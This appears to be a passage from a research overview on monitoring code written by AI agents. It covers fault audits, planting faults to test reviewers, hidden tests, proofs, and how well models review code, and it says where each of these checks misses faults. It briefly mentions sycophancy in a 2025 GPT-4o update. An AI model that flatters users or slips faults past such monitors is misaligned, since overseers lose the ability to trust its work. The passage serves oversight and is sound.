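Each model's tests catch 15 points fewer of its own mistakes than the other model's tests do, so each misses some mistakes that the other catches. Suppose instead that B's tests caught 80% of B's mistakes and A's tests caught 65% of them. B's tests would then be 15 points better on both models' mistakes. Having B check A's work would still help, but only because B writes better tests, and there would be no need for A to check B's work. With 300 mistakes from each model, the 95% margin of error on the average difference would be about five points.

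This comparison would miss any blind spot that all the models share, so the researchers should also have people write tests from the same descriptions. Mistakes that people catch and every model misses would be the clearest sign of a shared blind spot. For each missed mistake, the researchers should record whether a test reached the faulty behaviour and accepted the wrong answer, or no test reached it. More varied inputs could help tests reach the faulty behaviour, but recognising the wrong answer requires someone or something that understands the task differently.

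## Monitoring code written by AI agents

A person who reads an agent's change may notice a misunderstanding that the agent also wrote into its tests. But coding agents can produce more changes than a team has time to read, so the team has to decide which ones to read and what it can conclude about the rest.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the main version. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled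 about 90% of them as AI-authored. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI.

Quality seemed to hold up, because the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But people were reading less of the code. The number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%.

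A count of reverts includes a fault only if someone notices the wrong behaviour, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. If an agent makes `mean` return 0 on days without orders and nobody checks the reports for those days, nobody will revert the change.

The share of changes that people revert can stay the same even when more changes are faulty. Suppose 1% of 10,000 changes are faulty, and people notice and revert a fifth of those, which is 20 changes, or 0.2% of the total. If the faulty share doubles to 2% but people notice and revert only a tenth, the revert share is still 0.2%. The study doesn't show that this happened, but it could have, with fewer people reading the code. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents, and they claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

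*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which 81% of 300 engineering leaders said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging tools. Because the figure counts organisations rather than code changes, it can't show whether AI-written changes fail more often than human ones.

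### One monthly audit

A team can look for the unnoticed faults directly. Suppose its agents make 10,000 changes in a month. The team first writes down what counts as a serious fault, such as a wrong charge, lost data or a security hole. After all the usual checks, it draws 300 of the changes at random. Experienced reviewers compare each one closely with the request, run the code, and find no serious faults.

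The zero-failure bound gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the share of faulty changes, or 100 changes. This assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious fault. If they catch only 60% of them, the 1% limit applies only to changes with a fault they would have caught, and the limit on all faulty changes rises to about 1.7% (1% divided by 0.6), or 170 changes.

### Planting faults to test the reviewers

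The team can measure the 60% by planting faults. It takes 50 other changes, puts one serious fault into each, and mixes them with the 300 so that the reviewers can't tell them apart. If the reviewers find 30 of the 50 faults, their detection rate is about 60%. The team must make sure the planted faults never reach users.

With only 50 planted faults, the true detection rate could be from 45% to 74%. A team that wants 95% confidence in the whole calculation can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each part. The limit from the random sample then rises to 1.2%, the lowest plausible detection rate is 45%, and the ceiling becomes 2.7%, or 270 changes. Planting 200 faults and finding 120 would lower the ceiling to 2.3%.

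Repeated reviews of the same planted defects give much weaker evidence than reviews of new ones. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI review methods on eight cases with planted defects, running each method three times per case. One method found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If the 24 runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Correcting for the repeated cases raised that figure to about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

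The planted faults also need to resemble real ones. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* recounts how Briand and colleagues tested inspection methods by putting 15 to 29 defects back into each of several requirements documents, using defects that had arisen during the writing or been found later in development. A software team can reuse its own past bugs in the same way. But somebody found all of those bugs, so the detection rate measured with them may be too high for bugs that nobody finds. If reviewers catch only 20% of the real faults, the simple ceiling rises from 1.7% to 5%.

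*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) illustrates two useful precautions. The researcher planted defects in 25 pull requests and wrote a scoring rule for each defect before opening the pull request, so that a vague remark about the right file could not count as finding the defect. The researcher also included five pull requests with no planted defect to measure how often a reviewer raises a false alarm. But five is very few, and a reviewer who approves all five could still be rejecting up to 45% of correct changes.

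### Sampling the risky parts more heavily

Some changes can do much more damage than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 changes affect payments or logins. A random sample of 300 will include only about 30 of them, so the team may prefer to draw 150 from this group and 150 from the rest. If the reviewers find no faults, these are the 95% ceilings, before any correction for faults they miss:

| Changes reviewed | Payments and logins | Other changes | All changes |
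|---|---|---|---|
| 30 risky, 270 other | 9.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 150 risky, 150 other | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The team learns much more about payments and logins and somewhat less about the program as a whole.

If the reviewers find faults, the team has to weight them. Suppose they find six faulty changes in the risky group and one elsewhere. Each reviewed change in the risky group represents 6.7 changes, and each of the others represents 60. That gives an estimate of 40 faulty changes in the risky group and 60 elsewhere, or 1% of all changes. Dividing the seven faulty changes by the 300 reviewed would give 2.3%. Correcting for a detection rate of 60% raises the estimate from 100 faulty changes to about 167.

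Reviewers can also report a fault where there is none, so someone should confirm each finding. *Soei* (2026) studied whether coding agents had checked their own work. To test an automatic classifier, the first author inspected random samples of 30 cases, but misread some at first because some of the agents' checks didn't look like tests. The study corrected its final estimate for the classifier's measured errors.

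### What other checks add

An audit estimates how many faults got through, but it finds only a few of them. Other checks can run on every change.

Hidden tests, which the agent hasn't seen, check whether its code meets the request in cases that somebody else chose. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. One kind of database query was supposed to reject any value other than True or False. The agent wrote a patch that rejected values "not in (True, False)" and added its own test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepted 1, and a hidden test failed. Hidden tests can also miss cases their writer didn't think of, and if the same model wrote both the tests and the code, the tests may miss the same cases as the code.

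Mutation checks measure whether the agent's tests would notice altered code, but not whether the code did the right job to begin with.

Proof suits small parts of a program where a mistake would be expensive, such as refund calculations, but the specification may require too little. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes 12 small programs with machine-checked proofs, each paired with a version containing a planted defect, such as a specification that guaranteed too little about the result. The proof tool accepted all 24 versions. An AI auditor found 10 of the 12 defects at first and all 12 after retries, and it accepted all the clean versions. It is therefore worth having a person or another model review the specification too, though 12 planted defects are weak evidence of how well this works.

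None of these checks shows whether anyone on the team understands the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent auditors without help from AI, and that work on it stop if they can't. People who understand a program can still overlook its bugs, but they are better able to fix it.

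### How well models review code

In model review, a second model reads each change and reports problems. Researchers have measured its success on very different kinds of code.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) asked six models whether short Python and Java programs met their requirements. Other studies used real pull requests, each with a known bug. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 from 98 open-source projects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 174 from Python projects and tested somewhat older models. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 265 changes that had introduced security flaws into software such as the Firefox browser. Guo and colleagues had weaker models judge a stronger agent's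 patches, with some help from automatically generated tests.

| Study | Code under review | Faults caught | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag | Short programs | About 99% | 3.7–5.9% |
| Yang, He and colleagues | Real changes with a known bug | 71.9% (best model) | Not measured |
| Pereira and colleagues | Real changes with a known bug | About 33% (best systems) | Not measured |
| Yang, Yang and colleagues | Real changes with a security flaw | 32.5–78.1% | Not measured |
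| Guo and colleagues | Patches by a coding agent | 76% | 66% |

The 99% is a poor guide to ordinary work, where a reviewer may have to understand many files. Yang, He and colleagues found that models missed more bugs when the change was larger or the bug wasn't visible in the changed lines. Scores fell by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases. But the models are improving quickly. On the same 1,000 changes, the score of Anthropic's best model rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July, and newer models have come out since.

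Half of those 1,000 bugs had got past human reviewers, and the best model found 64.2% of that half. It missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so each kind of review catches some bugs that the other misses. However, a benchmark can include only bugs that were eventually found.

Guo and colleagues show why it can be hard to judge a patch by reading it. Of the 154 runs in their main set, 101 failed the official tests, most often because the patch left out required behaviour. Missing code doesn't appear in a list of changed lines, and a small model given only those lines accepted all nine incomplete patches in one group. When the researchers supplied the official test results, two of six models judged all 122 patches in another group correctly. Those perfect scores are less impressive because the same tests had defined the right answers.

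Models are also less reliable at finding bugs that break rules the code doesn't mention. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. For bugs that broke a profession's unwritten conventions, such as taxing all income at one rate instead of in bands, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model.

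Adding more models helps less than you would expect from their separate scores. In the security study, all eight models together missed 23 of the 265 flaws, though they would probably have missed none if their misses had been independent. In 68% of misses, the model had reported a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly. A developer who followed that explanation might repair the wrong thing.

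Developers' opinions of a review tool can also mislead. Pereira and colleagues found that 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool caught only 8.1% of the known bugs. They recommend testing a tool on known bugs before relying on it, which is the same method as planting faults to test human reviewers.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes such a test for AI-written scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of the defects. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most clean changes, though most of those objections were to real weaknesses in the code or its tests. Farrag also found that false alarms had been overcounted. Under the original benchmark's labels, models that had to explain and fix the code appeared to reject 20.3%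 of correct programs, but the figure fell to 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels.

### A record of what was measured

A short record can stop a reader from treating all of these results as the same kind of evidence. This invented example covers one month of agent-written changes to an online shop:

| Property | How the team measured it | Cases | Result and bound | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
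| Changes contain no serious fault | Close review of a random sample by people who found 30 of 50 planted faults | 300 of 10,000 changes | None found; at most 2.7% faulty | Faults harder to spot than the planted ones |
| The checkout works as requested | Tests written by people and hidden from the agent | 400 tests | All passed; no bound on the failure rate | Orders unlike those in the tests |
| The agent's tests notice altered code | Mutation testing | 2,000 mutants | 62% killed | Code that is missing or does the wrong job |
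| A refund never exceeds the payment | Machine-checked proof | Every input the specification allows | Proved | Whether the database supplies the right payment |
| The latest version doesn't crash | Staged release to a random 1% of users | 30,000 visits | No crashes; at most 0.01% of visits | Crashes that happen only on rare dates |
| Pages load within a second at the busiest times | Never measured | 0 | None | Everything |
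| Blind customers can use the checkout | Never measured | 0 | None | Everything |

The testers chose the 400 hidden tests by hand, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, even though the tests outnumber the 300 reviewed changes. The record should also include the version of the program and the model behind the agent, since the results may not apply if either changes.

The last two rows are probably the easiest to leave out, because no tool produces them. Someone has to go through what users need and note which needs have no result. For OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, sycophancy would have been such a row. A property that nobody has thought of will still be missing from the record.

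### The case against heavier monitoring

This monitoring takes time and money. If each close review takes an hour, reviewing the 300 real changes and 50 planted faults will occupy more than two people full-time for a month. If 1% of changes are faulty, the reviewers will find only about two real faults. In the study by Yang, He and colleagues, the best model cost $2.97 per review, so using it to review all 10,000 changes would cost about $30,000 a month.

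Reviews can also delay releases. Before output grew at the company that He and colleagues studied, the slowest 10% of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

False alarms become a bigger problem when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 changes are faulty, and a model has the same error rates as those in Farrag's study when they had to explain and fix the code. It would flag about 99 of the faulty changes and 584 of the correct ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. With the rates from Guo and colleagues, only about one in 87 would be real, and developers would soon stop reading the alarms.

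Critics can ask why AI-written code needs more monitoring than human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared how often pull requests by agents and by people led to later bugs, and found the differences were generally not statistically significant.

That study traced only bugs that somebody had found, so it has the same weakness as a count of reverts. Even if the true bug rates are equal, a team that doubles its output will introduce twice as many bugs, while people read a smaller share of the code.

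An audit doesn't have to delay releases, because reviewers can examine the sample afterward. Only changes to systems such as payments need to wait for approval. The cost of an audit doesn't have to rise with the number of changes either. If reviewers find no faults in a sample of 300, the ceiling on the fault rate is about 1% whether the agents made 10,000 changes or a million, although 1% of a million is 10,000 faulty changes. Review by a model can also be cheaper. In the study by Yang, He and colleagues, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna found about 56% of the bugs for roughly 60 cents per review.

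The objection about false alarms is harder to answer. A team can require each alarm to include an input on which the code fails, which a developer can run quickly. This would remove many false alarms, but also some correct alarms, since a model may detect a fault that it can't easily reproduce.

For an internal tool whose faults are easy to repair, the critics are probably right, and a staged release with quick rollback may be enough. The case for an audit is much stronger when a fault could go unnoticed for months or cause irreversible damage. A small team could review 25 changes a month and combine the results after a year. But the combined figure would be an average for the year, and if the team switched to a new model in November, only 50 of the 300 reviews would cover that model's code.
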